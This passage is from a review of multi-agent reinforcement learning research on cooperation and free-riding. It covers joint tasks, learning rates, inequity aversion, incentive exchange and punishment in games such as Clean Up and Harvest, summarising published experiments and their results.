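The team does best when all three agents choose arm 2, which pays an average of 12 per round. The best alternative sends two agents to arm 3 and one to arm 1, for an average of 9. But if the others choose at random, both will join an agent on arm 2 only one time in 25. That agent averages about 0.16, compared with about 3.4 on arm 1. The solo arm therefore pays far more early on, even though failing at the joint arm carries no penalty.

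A reward of zero is also hard to interpret. The group may have been too small or unlucky, or the arm may be a decoy that never gives a reward. An agent acting alone can try arm 2 a thousand times without learning anything about what reward three agents would get from it.

In Ledford and Regli's 2025 algorithm, agents share what they have learned after every round. They first assume that each arm needs the whole team, then lower that number if a smaller group succeeds and raise it after repeated failures. The algorithm earned more than the methods it was compared with and came close to a planner that knew all the arms' properties. It relies on free, instant communication and on agents working to maximize the team's total reward. An agent that maximized only its own share would average 4 on arm 2 with the others but 4.2 alone on arm 1, so it would leave the group.

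In *Cost of Structural Learning under Censored Feedback*, Ledford and Regli (2026) examined a larger problem with five agents and ten tasks. One task needed all five agents, and two were impossible because they needed more than five. The researchers measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best plan. Agents learning independently lost reward at a steady rate throughout 10,000 rounds, and their losses grew quickly when tasks required larger groups. When a central planner chose the groups, most of the losses came early.

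The planner starts by trying one agent on a task and adds another after five failures in a row. Once a group succeeds, the planner stops searching for the right group size and estimates how often the task gives a reward. In a decentralised version, all five agents first try each task together. They then exchange information every 50 rounds and when one of them changes its estimate of how many agents a task needs.

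| Method | Regret after 10,000 rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Central planner | 4,500 | 100,000 |
| Decentralised coordination | 13,700 | 4,303 |

Coordinated exploration helps because agents deliberately try the same task in a large enough group, instead of leaving this to chance. The decentralised version needed about 23 times fewer messages, but its regret was three times as high.

The method can still abandon a good joint task too soon. Suppose a task needs all five agents and succeeds 20 percent of the time when they all attempt it. The full team has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row, and the central planner would then rule the task out for good. Ledford and Regli's proof of low regret would require 83 failures at each group size in this case, and it assumes that the team knows a minimum success rate for every feasible task. Their experiments also kept the required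 group sizes fixed. If those sizes changed over time, a team could keep using outdated estimates.

### Slower learning and more exploration

Learning more slowly may also keep agents from giving up on the joint task. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two agents that repeatedly hunt stag or hare without knowing the rewards. Hunting stag together gives each agent 4, hunting stag alone gives nothing, and hunting hare always gives 1. Both agents start out equally likely to choose either option. After each round, an agent becomes more likely to repeat the option it just chose, depending on the total reward that option has earned so far. About half the pairs ended up hunting stag at the fastest learning rate, compared with about 90 percent at a tenth of that rate.

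Learning speed matters because early rounds influence fast learners much more than slow ones. If both agents hunt stag in the first round, which happens one time in four, fast learners become certain to hunt stag again, while for slow learners the probability rises from 50 to only 55 percent. If an agent hunts hare instead, its probability of choosing hare again rises to 62.5 percent for a fast learner but only 51.25 percent for a slow one.

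Slow learning helps here because stag is already the better option with a random partner, averaging 2 compared with 1 for hare. Fast learners can miss this after an unlucky start, while slow learners are more likely to average out the bad luck. In the worked example with a penalty, the joint task averages 0 with a random partner and the solo task averages 1. A slower learner would estimate those averages more accurately and still choose to work alone.

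Occasional mistakes also helped the fast learners. Stag hunting was most common when each agent had a 20 to 30 percent chance of doing the opposite of what it had chosen. More frequent mistakes reduced the benefit, although slow learners still did well with mistakes up to about half the time. The simulations somewhat resemble an experiment with 45 pairs of people, in which both partners chose stag in 56 percent of rounds and both chose hare in 27 percent. But unlike the simulated agents, the people could watch each other move before committing to a choice.

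In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from moderate exploration in a different game. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in a productive environment. If either defects, the environment becomes unproductive and neither earns anything until it recovers. It has a 5 percent chance of recovering at each step. When agents valued future rewards highly but explored little, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation. With moderate exploration, all of them did except those that ruled out an action completely. Too much exploration weakened cooperation because agents that had learned to cooperate did so less consistently.

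Geng and colleagues caution that this may not hold for tasks that need a coordinated series of actions. More random steps won't necessarily lead an agent to try a different plan, and may stop it from carrying out its current one. In Coop Mining, for instance, a miner that moves more randomly may be less likely to reach the gold while its partner is there.

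## The view that free-riding persists when fewer are needed than are present

According to the third view, agents that learn from their own rewards will free-ride when only some of them are needed to produce a public good, even after the group has learned how to produce it. Much of the evidence comes from Clean Up, the game about a polluted river.

### The river and the orchard

In the version Hughes and colleagues used, five agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. At each step, more waste has a 50 percent chance of appearing in the river. Apples stop growing when waste covers 40 percent of the river. Every episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned the river.

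The cleaning beam only reaches waste a short distance in front of the agent, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and apples that ripen while the agent is away go to whoever stayed. If all five agents ate equal shares of the extra apples, the cleaner would get a fifth of what its work produced, and in practice it gets less because it returns to the orchard late.

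An agent gives up more apples by cleaning when others are already cleaning. When the river is full of waste, the orchard is empty, so an agent loses nothing by leaving it to clean. Once others are cleaning, there are plenty of apples, and an agent that leaves gives them up. A selfish agent that understood the game might therefore clean when nobody else did and stop as soon as somebody else started.

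In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, five selfish agents learned independently with a standard policy-gradient method. They failed to reach a good outcome for the group, and did worse than the equilibrium in which just enough agents work and the rest free-ride. Hughes and colleagues attribute such failures partly to delay. Staying in the orchard brings an immediate reward, while the damage from neglecting the river appears later and affects everyone, so it is hard for an agent to learn that its own behaviour contributed to the damage.

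### Guilt and envy as reward terms

Hughes and colleagues then made the agents averse to inequity, using a model that economists had developed to explain why people often give up money for a fairer outcome. Each agent keeps a running total of every agent's recent rewards, in which older rewards count for less. At each step it learns from

own reward − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead)

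The shortfall is how far the agent's total is behind another agent's, and the lead is how far it is ahead. Each is zero if there is no gap in that direction, and each is averaged over all the other agents. Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose three agents have been eating and have running totals of 10, while two have been cleaning and have totals of 0. An eater with the guilt term is ahead of two of the other four agents by 10, so its average lead is 5 and it loses 0.25 at every step. It would have to eat an apple every four steps to break even. A cleaner with the envy term has an average shortfall of 7.5 and loses 37.5 at every step.

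When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than selfish learners did. The agents learned that cleaning was the quickest way to reduce the penalty, because it gave the others more apples to eat. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty. Guilt seems to help largely because it penalizes an agent as soon as it free-rides, long before the apples run out.

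The envy term didn't help in Clean Up. An envious agent can narrow the gap in reward by fining an eater, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the eater's, but this doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Cleaning may even increase the cleaner's envy if others eat the new apples. In Harvest, a game about leaving apples to regrow, one envious agent among five was enough to make the others hold back, although the fines cancelled much of the gain.

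Guilt also has a start-up problem. If nobody cleans, nobody eats, and no agent is ahead of the others, so none feels guilty. In a simplified model, Hughes and colleagues show that the penalty for defecting grows with the number of cooperators, so guilt can sustain cooperation only once there are several. Clean Up is a favourable case because agents learn to cooperate early on. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Most of the population had to have the guilt term for the group to succeed, so it is a poor defence against selfish newcomers.

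### When free-riding replaces the start-up problem

Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game described earlier, shows both problems in the same environment. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster and colleagues put 24 independent learners on a map with 685 berry plants for 8,000 steps. Agents get a reward of 2 for berries of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster as more plants share their colour, and the gain from each additional plant grows as the colour spreads.

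The researchers varied the colours at the start and whether all the agents had the same favourite.

| Plants at the start | Agents' favourite colours | Reward | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| all one colour | the same for everyone | highest | none |
| all one colour | four equal groups | highest | none, though one group gains most |
| five colours, 137 plants each | the same for everyone | lower | free-riding |
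| five colours, 137 plants each | four equal groups | lowest | start-up problem and free-riding |

In the second setting, agents soon learned to leave a field of a single colour alone, even if the colour wasn't their favourite, so a uniform field is stable once it exists. In the third setting, the agents stopped planting at the monoculture fraction of 0.58 described earlier, even though they all wanted the same colour.

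Getting from 58 to 100 percent would require changing about 288 plants. That is 12 for each of the 24 agents in an episode of 8,000 steps, if nobody undid the work. The whole group would then eat much faster for the rest of the episode. But each plant is only about 0.15 percent of the field, and all 24 agents share the benefit of changing it. There are also more ripe berries by this stage, so an agent that spends time planting probably gives up more berries than it would have at the beginning.

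With rival groups, the difficulty came earlier, in getting agents to start cooperating. Köster and colleagues increased the share of agents that preferred yellow and found that hardly anyone planted the leading colour while the largest group was below a certain size. Above that size, planting rose quickly to the level needed to reach 58 percent, where free-riding became the problem. Sociologists call the number of contributors needed to start collective action a critical mass. A large yellow group made success possible, but some groups of that size still failed.

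Critical mass can also build gradually. In a longer run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 were split into groups of five, four and four. Each group first planted its own colour, then the blue group began planting red, and the yellow group followed. Supporting red gave these agents faster-growing berries, although they would have preferred a field of their own colour. Their planting would have been wasted if the red group had been too small to make progress.

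These results fit the earlier calculation with five agents and three needed, where contributing was worthwhile only when partners were moderately reliable. In the berry game, the colours tend to stay at about 20 percent each if no group starts working together, or one colour reaches about 58 percent if a group does. Better coordination moves agents from the first state to the second, but it doesn't give them a reason to do the remaining work.

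### Partners that clean only if others do

An agent's best choice changes if its partners respond to what it does. Agapiou and colleagues include several such partners in their tests of the seven-agent Clean Up.

| Agents under test | Partners | When the partners clean | What works best for the agents under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | always | eat and leave the cleaning to the partners |
| 4 | 3 | never | all clean at the same time, then eat |
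| 6 | 1 | when at least two others do | get two agents cleaning, and keep one at the river with the partner |
| 6 | 1 | when at least three others do | get three agents cleaning, and keep at least one at the river |
| 5 | 2 | when at least three others do | get the pair started, since they can do nearly all the cleaning |
| 2 | 5 | when at least three others do | get the partners started, then eat |

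If an agent's partner never cleans, the agent adds only its own cleaning. If the partner cleans once two others do, the second agent to clean adds the partner's work as well as its own. A third adds less than the second, because the partner would have joined anyway. Conditional cooperation can therefore make an agent pivotal even when its own work isn't needed to keep the river clean.

The group of five shows how this can protect cooperation. Suppose all five are cleaning and follow their rule strictly. If one stops, the remaining four each still see three others cleaning, so they continue. If a second stops, the remaining three each see only two others cleaning, so they stop too, and the second agent to leave loses its apples along with everyone else. But the two visitors aren't needed to keep the five cleaning, so they can free-ride safely once the cleaning has started.

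Getting the cleaning started is harder. Agapiou and colleagues write that at least three agents must clean before the five partners join in, but there are only two visitors, so at least one partner would presumably have to start on its own. A stricter condition would make starting even harder. If all seven agents cleaned only when the other six did, no one could free-ride, but all seven would be doing a job that needs about two. Another test partner avoids this problem by cleaning for the first 200 steps whatever the others do. This makes it easier to exploit for a while, although the agents under test earn more if they do some cleaning so that it keeps cleaning too.

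These tests show how to respond to a conditional partner, but they don't show whether an agent can learn to become one. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this from their own rewards in two-player games. Their agent predicts how the other player will respond and uses its own value estimates to judge the result from that player's position. It learns a cooperative policy that counts this value in an action's favour and a hostile policy that counts it against the action. If the other player repeatedly acts less helpfully than expected, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps.

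In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two standard learners earned a total of 2 per round. When one of them played the switching agent instead, the total was 5.99 out of a possible 6. The method worked less well in CleanUp-Lite, a version of Clean Up on a four-by-five grid.

| Partner of the standard learner | Combined reward | Waste cleaned by the standard learner |
|---|---|---|
| another standard learner | 14 | 160 |
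| an agent that always cooperates | 18 | 160 |
| an agent that switches | 16 | 189 |

The switching agent apparently got its partner to clean more, but the pair earned less than when the partner faced steady cooperation. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. One likely problem is that the agent showed hostility largely by zapping, which stops the other player from doing anything, including cleaning, for five steps. Morri and colleagues limit the method to two players because the agent then knows whom to respond to. In a group of seven, hostility towards one idler could also hurt the agents that clean.

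CleanUp-Lite provides some evidence against a strong version of the third view. Two selfish independent learners of one type together earned about as much as agents trained on the pair's combined reward, and they shared the apples almost equally. With only two agents on a tiny map, each is likely to get a large share of the apples its cleaning produces, and it soon loses reward if it stops. Free-riding should therefore be a greater problem in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but none of these Clean Up experiments varies the number of cleaners needed while keeping group size fixed.

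### Who does the work in a successful group

Guilt makes agents care about the differences between rewards. Researchers can instead make them care about the total, but the most productive arrangement may leave one agent with all the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two aims. For two agents with equal weight, the value of rewards a and b is

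((a^ρ + b^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ)

where a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. Suppose two agents can earn 16 and 4 if one cleans for the other, or 9 each if they take turns. With ρ = 1, the uneven outcome is worth 10 and the equal one 9. With ρ = −1, the uneven outcome is worth only 6.4, so turn-taking is better. Wei and colleagues applied this to expected future rewards, and their agents earned more and shared it more equally than selfish or inequity-averse agents. Altruism encouraged agents to clean, while fairness encouraged them to do so mutually. However, each agent had to know the others' rewards.

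*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same predictor on another agent's observations and actions. An agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 can therefore infer that another agent gains reward by eating one.

In the five-agent version of Escape Room, one of their games, at least three agents must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and every agent at the door when it opens gets 10. The best total is 17, with three agents pulling and two leaving. An agent at the lever can't be at the door, so it loses 1 even when the door wouldn't open without it, and selfish learners never pulled. The best agents using predicted rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.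 But the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Keeping a record of who had gained in earlier episodes spread the losses around but lowered the total to about a quarter of the best possible.

Mohamed and colleagues also trained five agents in Clean Up, where selfish learners rarely cleaned. They compared benevolent agents, which value the others' average gains, with inequity-averse ones.

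| | Benevolent, with true rewards | Inequity-averse, with predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten by the group | 1,530 | about 1,350 |
| Poorest agent's reward | almost nothing | close to the average of 270 |
| Who cleaned | the two poorest did 96 percent | each did about a fifth |

The benevolent group earned more total reward, but three of its five agents together did only 4 percent of the cleaning, and the richest agent ate a third of the apples. This might be an efficient division of labour, though the cleaners got almost none of the benefit. A group may have few cleaners either because it divides the work efficiently or because it neglects the work, so in a Clean Up variant for language models, *OpenSocialJax* also checks whether the total amount of cleaning falls.

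The more equal group depended on a further change to inequity aversion. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner is about to benefit from new apples. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added an estimate of what each agent would earn next. This worked when agents could see the whole map but failed when each saw only a 15-by-15 area, because the estimates were based on views of different places. Benevolent agents that used the estimates to adjust their policy updates, rather than their rewards, kept cooperating even with the limited view.

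The method still assumes that agents can see one another's observations and actions during training. It also predicts another agent's reward accurately only if both agents value the same things. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others, agents using the method still shared rewards more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards. But the two agents ate about as many apples as the rest, so they earned about twice as much.

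Fairness methods can do harm when agents have unequal roles. In *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), ten agents played Harvest, with apples worth 1.5 to half the agents and 0.5 to the rest. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. Under another fairness method, the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward agents with their beams, which reduced the gap by hurting the richer group.

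Demir and colleagues instead compare agents by where each one's running total falls between its own lowest and highest so far. They also let agents pass this information to others they can see, and give a stronger social preference to agents whose actions have more effect. With these changes, both types harvested more sustainably and fought less. The designer must choose the extra weights in advance, and the method assumes that agents report their results honestly.

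They didn't test the method in Clean Up, where adjusting for each agent's range could hide free-riding. Suppose a permanent cleaner's running total has never exceeded 2, while an eater's often reaches 20. The method would rate the cleaner at 2 as doing as well as the eater at 20. It would treat the gap as a difference in their circumstances, even if the gap exists only because the cleaner does the eater's share of the work.

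### Incentives exchanged between agents

Agents can also change one another's rewards directly. These incentives are often a fixed size, which may become too small if the rewards in the environment grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, base the incentives on differences between agents' rewards. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from.

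In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. The exchange swaps these last two payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating then gives −1 and defecting −3; against a defector, cooperating gives 0 and defecting −2. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases, even if all the payoffs double. By contrast, guilt at Hughes and colleagues' setting of 0.05 would reduce the lone defector's payoff only from 0 to −0.15, which is still better than the −1 from cooperating.

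Altmann and colleagues tested the method with up to four agents in a coin-collecting game and twelve in Harvest. It maintained cooperation when they changed the size of the rewards during training, while a method with fixed incentives usually lost it. The fixed method did about as well when the rewards stayed the same, so the advantage is mainly robustness to changing rewards.

Clean Up would be a harder test. Agents in Harvest exchange incentives only with others in view, and under that rule an agent eating in the orchard might never exchange anything with the one cleaning the river. The method also relies on agents replying promptly and truthfully. A free-rider can avoid the penalty for a while by not telling its neighbours what it earned, and a false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. If no agents take part in the exchange, they learn only from their own rewards and have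 the same reasons to free-ride as before.

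## The view that cooperation depends on punishment

Most of the remedies for free-riding described so far require a designer to change what agents learn from. In many gridworlds, however, agents can already hurt each other with a beam. According to the fourth view, when a public good needs work from only some of the agents, they keep producing it only if they make free-riders worse off for idling.

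A fine changes the earlier calculation in a simple way. If an idler expects to lose f,

gain from contributing = b × P(K = M−1) − c + f

With five agents, three needed, a benefit of b = 4 and a contribution cost of c = 1, contributing is worthwhile when each other agent contributes between 29 and 71 percent of the time. An expected fine of 0.5 for not contributing widens that range to between 17 and 83 percent. A group that settles at the upper limit then succeeds about 96 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without the fine. An expected fine above 1 makes contributing worthwhile whatever the others do, so it would also get cooperation started when few agents contribute. However, early in training there may be no agent that imposes the fine.

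Cooperation doesn't always depend on punishment. An arrangement in which exactly three of five agents contribute is already an equilibrium, so the work can continue without punishment. Punishment matters more when agents can't settle who should work, or when every extra contribution helps, as in the berry game, where planting stopped at 58 percent of the field.

### Why punishing is itself a public good

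Suppose five agents, A to E, can each give up 5 points to produce 3 for every member of the group, including themselves. If all five contribute, each earns 15 − 5 = 10. If E contributes nothing, it earns 12 and the others earn 7. Now suppose any agent can also give up 1 point to take 3 away from another. The table shows what each agent earns while E contributes nothing.

| Agent | Nobody punishes | A punishes E | A punishes everyone else | A, B and C each punish D and E |
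|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| E | 12 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

When A punishes E, E earns 9 by idling, less than the 10 it would get by contributing. If E goes back to contributing, A, B, C and D each gain 3, but only A has given up reward to punish E, so B, C and D are second-order free-riders. Since one punisher is enough here, all four agents are in a volunteer's dilemma. A does better by giving up 1 to punish E than by continuing to lose 3, but it would do better still if B punished E instead.

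Independent learners face the same difficulty as with gifting, because A loses 1 immediately but gets the extra 3 only after E has learned to contribute.

A could also punish second-order free-riders, the agents that leave the punishing to A. If A does this alone, it gets a reward of 3, the lowest in the group. If B and C join in, all three earn more than D or E. Punishing second-order free-riders is therefore worthwhile only when enough agents do it, so punishment is also hard to start.

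### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn whom to punish by watching the rest of the group. They tested these agents in two games that each combine a start-up problem with a free-rider problem. The first was a version of the berry game with 16 agents, 384 berry plants and three berry colours. Half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green and none prefer blue. The second was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, so agents that clean different kinds cancel out each other's work.

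An agent's colour shows others what it has been doing. An agent that plants a red berry turns red, for example, and one that eats without working eventually turns grey. In an early version of the berry game, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders. The researchers fixed this by making agents turn grey less often as one colour took over the field. The problem shows that when agents are punished based on appearance, they may learn to look busy.

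The sanction has two stages. The first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps without another hit. A second hit on a marked agent removes it from the game for 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10, the reward for ten apples.

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that estimates whether the group would disapprove of what the agent is looking at. The classifier learns from a public record of every time one agent had another in range, including what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Agents don't need to know one another's rewards or policies.

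The agent then receives a built-in reward for firing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it doesn't. The reward was 1 in the river game, the same as for an apple, and 0.2 in the berry game, a fifth of the reward for an ordinary berry. The researchers didn't specify which behaviour agents should punish. If agents happened to zap grey agents slightly more often early in training, the classifiers learned this pattern, the built-in reward made such zapping more common, and idling was punished more often.

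Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm and could also zap, but had neither the classifier nor the built-in reward. Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with classifiers got the leading colour to cover more than half the field on average, and earned more than groups without them. In ten runs of the river game, groups with classifiers concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These earnings include losses from being zapped but exclude the built-in reward.

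The groups with classifiers earned more even though they zapped about as often as the other groups in the berry game and more often in the river game. Their targets were different. In the berry game, planting the leading colour was a safer choice, relative to idling or planting the second most common colour, than it was in groups without classifiers.

The outcome varied a lot between runs, and some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. The method strengthens whatever pattern appears early, so it can help a group agree on a colour but not choose a good one.

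Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but not as well as agents with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, instead of being stopped after 50 or 100 million steps as in the main experiments, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell.

They offer two possible explanations for the fall. Stray zaps may hit agents that have just started working, which trains the classifiers to label work as disapproved. Or, once idling has become rare, the classifiers may no longer receive examples of agents punishing it and may stop labelling it as disapproved. Either way, the norm lasted because the designers stopped part of the learning at a suitable moment.

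### Paying agents to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, changed what an agent gains or loses by punishing. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds per episode. Punishment after each round could be direct, where the two players decide whether to punish each other, or third-party, where agents that took no part in the round decide whether to punish the players.

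An agent that punished another lost 10 reward, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher got back either 7, for a net loss of 3, or 12, for a net gain of 2. It got nothing back for punishing a cooperator.

Agents also had public reputations. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1, while punishing a defector raised it by 2 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some experiments, agents chose their partners by reputation, so a good reputation could bring an agent more games. This might have made punishing defectors worthwhile even at a loss of 3.

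When punishing a defector reduced the punisher's reward by 3, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, with or without partner selection. When it raised the reward by 2, every population learned both. This is fairly strong evidence that these learners won't punish at an immediate loss. It is weaker evidence that reputation can't make up for that loss, because agents choose partners only at the start of an episode. To learn that punishing is worthwhile, an agent would have to connect a punishment with later invitations.

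When punishing did pay, the results depended on who could do it.

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Punishment of cooperators | Group's total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two players | lowest of the three | common early on, then rare | highest |
| agents outside the game | higher | continued | in between |
| both | highest, and reached soonest | continued | lowest |

The populations that cooperated most earned least because mistakenly punishing a cooperator does so much damage. It lowers the group's total payoff by 13, while punishing a defector lowers it by only 1, since the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. Where both players and outsiders could punish, there were twice as many chances to make that mistake.

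Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that outside punishers were slower to learn to tell defectors from cooperators because cooperation rose so quickly that they met few defectors. Populations with direct punishment defected for about 350 episodes, which gave them plenty of practice. Afterwards they seldom punished cooperators, but they punished so little overall that some agents kept defecting.

Partner selection had a smaller effect. Agents learned to choose cooperators nearly every time, which raised cooperation somewhat in populations with direct punishment. Without partner selection, those populations went through small cycles in which defection rose, agents punished it, and defection fell again.

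*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that made punishing profitable by giving the fine to the punisher. The experiment paired independent Q-learners at random at every step. Each agent chose whether to contribute to a public good and named an action to penalise. If its partner had taken that action, the agent collected the fine from the partner.

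Contributing cost 1, and the group shared twice the total contributed. In a group of 64, a contributor therefore got back only about 0.03 from its own contribution. Few agents contributed without fines, but more than 90 percent did with them, in groups of 32, 64 and 128. The fines ranged from 20 times the cost of contributing in the smallest group to 300 times in the largest.

With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents ended up contributing and penalising free-riders. About ten others contributed but penalised other contributors, and about four free-rode and penalised contributors. By then, with 60 of the 64 agents contributing, penalising contributors would have earned an agent about 150 per step, compared with about 10 for penalising free-riders.

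So it is surprising that so many agents kept penalising free-riding. Early on, when most agents free-rode, penalising it was the profitable choice, and this pushed agents towards contributing. The rules do not keep it profitable once most agents contribute. In their analysis of the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Schmid and colleagues found that strategies could replace one another in a cycle, with no stable equilibrium. They suggest that learning may have settled on cooperation because the agents explored less and less. If the agents had kept exploring, more of them might have learned to fine contributors.

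### Practice on a harmless rule

Both sets of experiments treat punishing as a single choice, but in a gridworld an agent also has to recognise an offender, reach it and aim. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents learn these skills and found that an apparently pointless rule can help them learn (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2022).

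Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 each. There were plenty of berries, so the agents had no reason to compete. One colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, each berry it ate was worth only 1. Agents with no rule about the poisonous berry never learned to avoid it, because by the time the effect appeared, they had eaten many other berries and couldn't tell which had caused it.

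In a second version, eating the poisonous berry gave an agent a mark that only the others could see. When one agent fired at another, the shooter lost 20 and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35, for a net gain of 15. A third version added what the researchers call a "silly rule", which also marked agents that ate berries of a second, harmless colour.

| Rules | Did agents learn to avoid the poison? | Group's reward |
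|---|---|---|
| none | no | lowest after the initial learning |
| against the poisonous berry | yes | higher |
| against the poisonous berry and a harmless one | yes, sooner and more thoroughly | highest for a period in the middle of training |

Agents consistently stopped firing at unmarked agents first, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. The harmless rule helped because it produced more offenders early on. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skills whichever berry it ate, so practice with one rule carries over to the other. To obey the rules, however, an agent has to learn separately which colours to avoid.

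To check this, Köster and colleagues put single agents in an empty room with one object and recorded how soon they approached it. Agents trained with the harmless rule were quicker to fire at a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations trained with only the useful rule, those that punished more often early in training spent much less time poisoned later. The link was weaker among populations trained with both rules, all of which punished a lot.

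The experiment has no joint task and no free-riding, because an agent that eats the poisonous berry mainly harms itself. It is relevant to the fourth view because it shows that agents must learn to punish well before punishment can change what others do. If offences are rare in a group from the start, its agents may never get enough practice at punishing.

Each successful punishment also reduces the group's total reward by 20, the value of five berries. The group still gained overall because agents punished less once they had learned to obey.

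### Punishment or an attack on a rival

None of these experiments shows agents learning to punish free-riders from the task's ordinary rewards. Where punishment supported cooperation, the designers had made punishing beneficial to the agents that did it.

| Experiment | Added or net reward for punishing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, smaller payment | −3 for punishing a defector | no punishment or cooperation |
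| Dasgupta and Musolesi, larger payment | +2 for punishing a defector | both |
| Schmid and colleagues | the whole fine | cooperation, with some agents fining cooperators |
| Köster and colleagues | +15 for punishing a marked agent | agents punished, then obeyed |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | +0.2 or +1 for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval | more coordinated work and higher reward |

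Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they "have not shown proof that punishment will evolve". Their environment rewarded punishment and defined what counted as an offence. Vinitsky and colleagues let the agents work out what counted as an offence, but still gave them a motive to punish. So the experiments are much stronger evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation than that learners will begin to punish unprompted.

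Agents learn to zap one another even without being separately rewarded for it. In Perolat and colleagues' apple game, agents zapped rivals to get more apples, and some did so to keep others out of a patch. But in a river-cleaning game, such attacks give idlers a reason to work only if cleaners are less likely to be zapped.

Counting zaps therefore can't show whether a group punishes free-riding. Researchers need to compare how likely idlers and workers are to be zapped, as Vinitsky and colleagues did. Even that comparison can mislead, because idlers in Clean Up spend their time among the apples, where agents fighting over food are likely to hit them. Idling might then be riskier than cleaning even if no agent had learned to respond to idling. The attacker's motive makes no difference to what the idler learns, but a cleaner that came back to eat would face the same attacks.

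A more direct test would place an idler and a cleaner at the same distance from the food and see which one the others zap. It could use trained agents that are no longer learning, as in Köster and colleagues' tests with single objects.

### When punishers survive in evolving populations

Evolutionary models start with some individuals that already punish, and show whether these punishers last. Second-order free-riding is one of two problems that *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) identifies for punishers who act alone. The problem recurs because somebody has to punish the non-punishers, then those who fail to punish them, and so on without end.

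The second problem appears when punishment succeeds. If everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so punishers and non-punishers earn the same. The number of punishers can then drift down by chance until it is low enough for free-riders to return. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a group may therefore sustain cooperation better if a few free-riders remain.

Learning agents have a similar problem. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers may have stopped recognizing punishable behavior once it became rare. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents punished less as defection fell, and some then went back to defecting.

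Pool punishment avoids part of this difficulty. Individuals pay into a punishment fund before the joint task begins, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Anyone who hasn't paid is easy to identify, even when everybody has contributed to the task, so the fund can also be used to punish second-order free-riders.

Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated such a fund on a grid where individuals imitate neighbours that earn more. Free-riders pay a full fine. Individuals that contribute to the task but not to the fund pay some fraction of it. Since these individuals and the punishers contribute equally to the task, they differ only in what they pay afterwards. Punishers do better when

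fraction × full fine > payment into the fund

If the payment is 1 and second-order free-riders pay half the fine, the full fine has to exceed 2. In Perc's simulations, the punishers disappeared when the fine was 1.99, and the second-order free-riders disappeared when it was 2.01.

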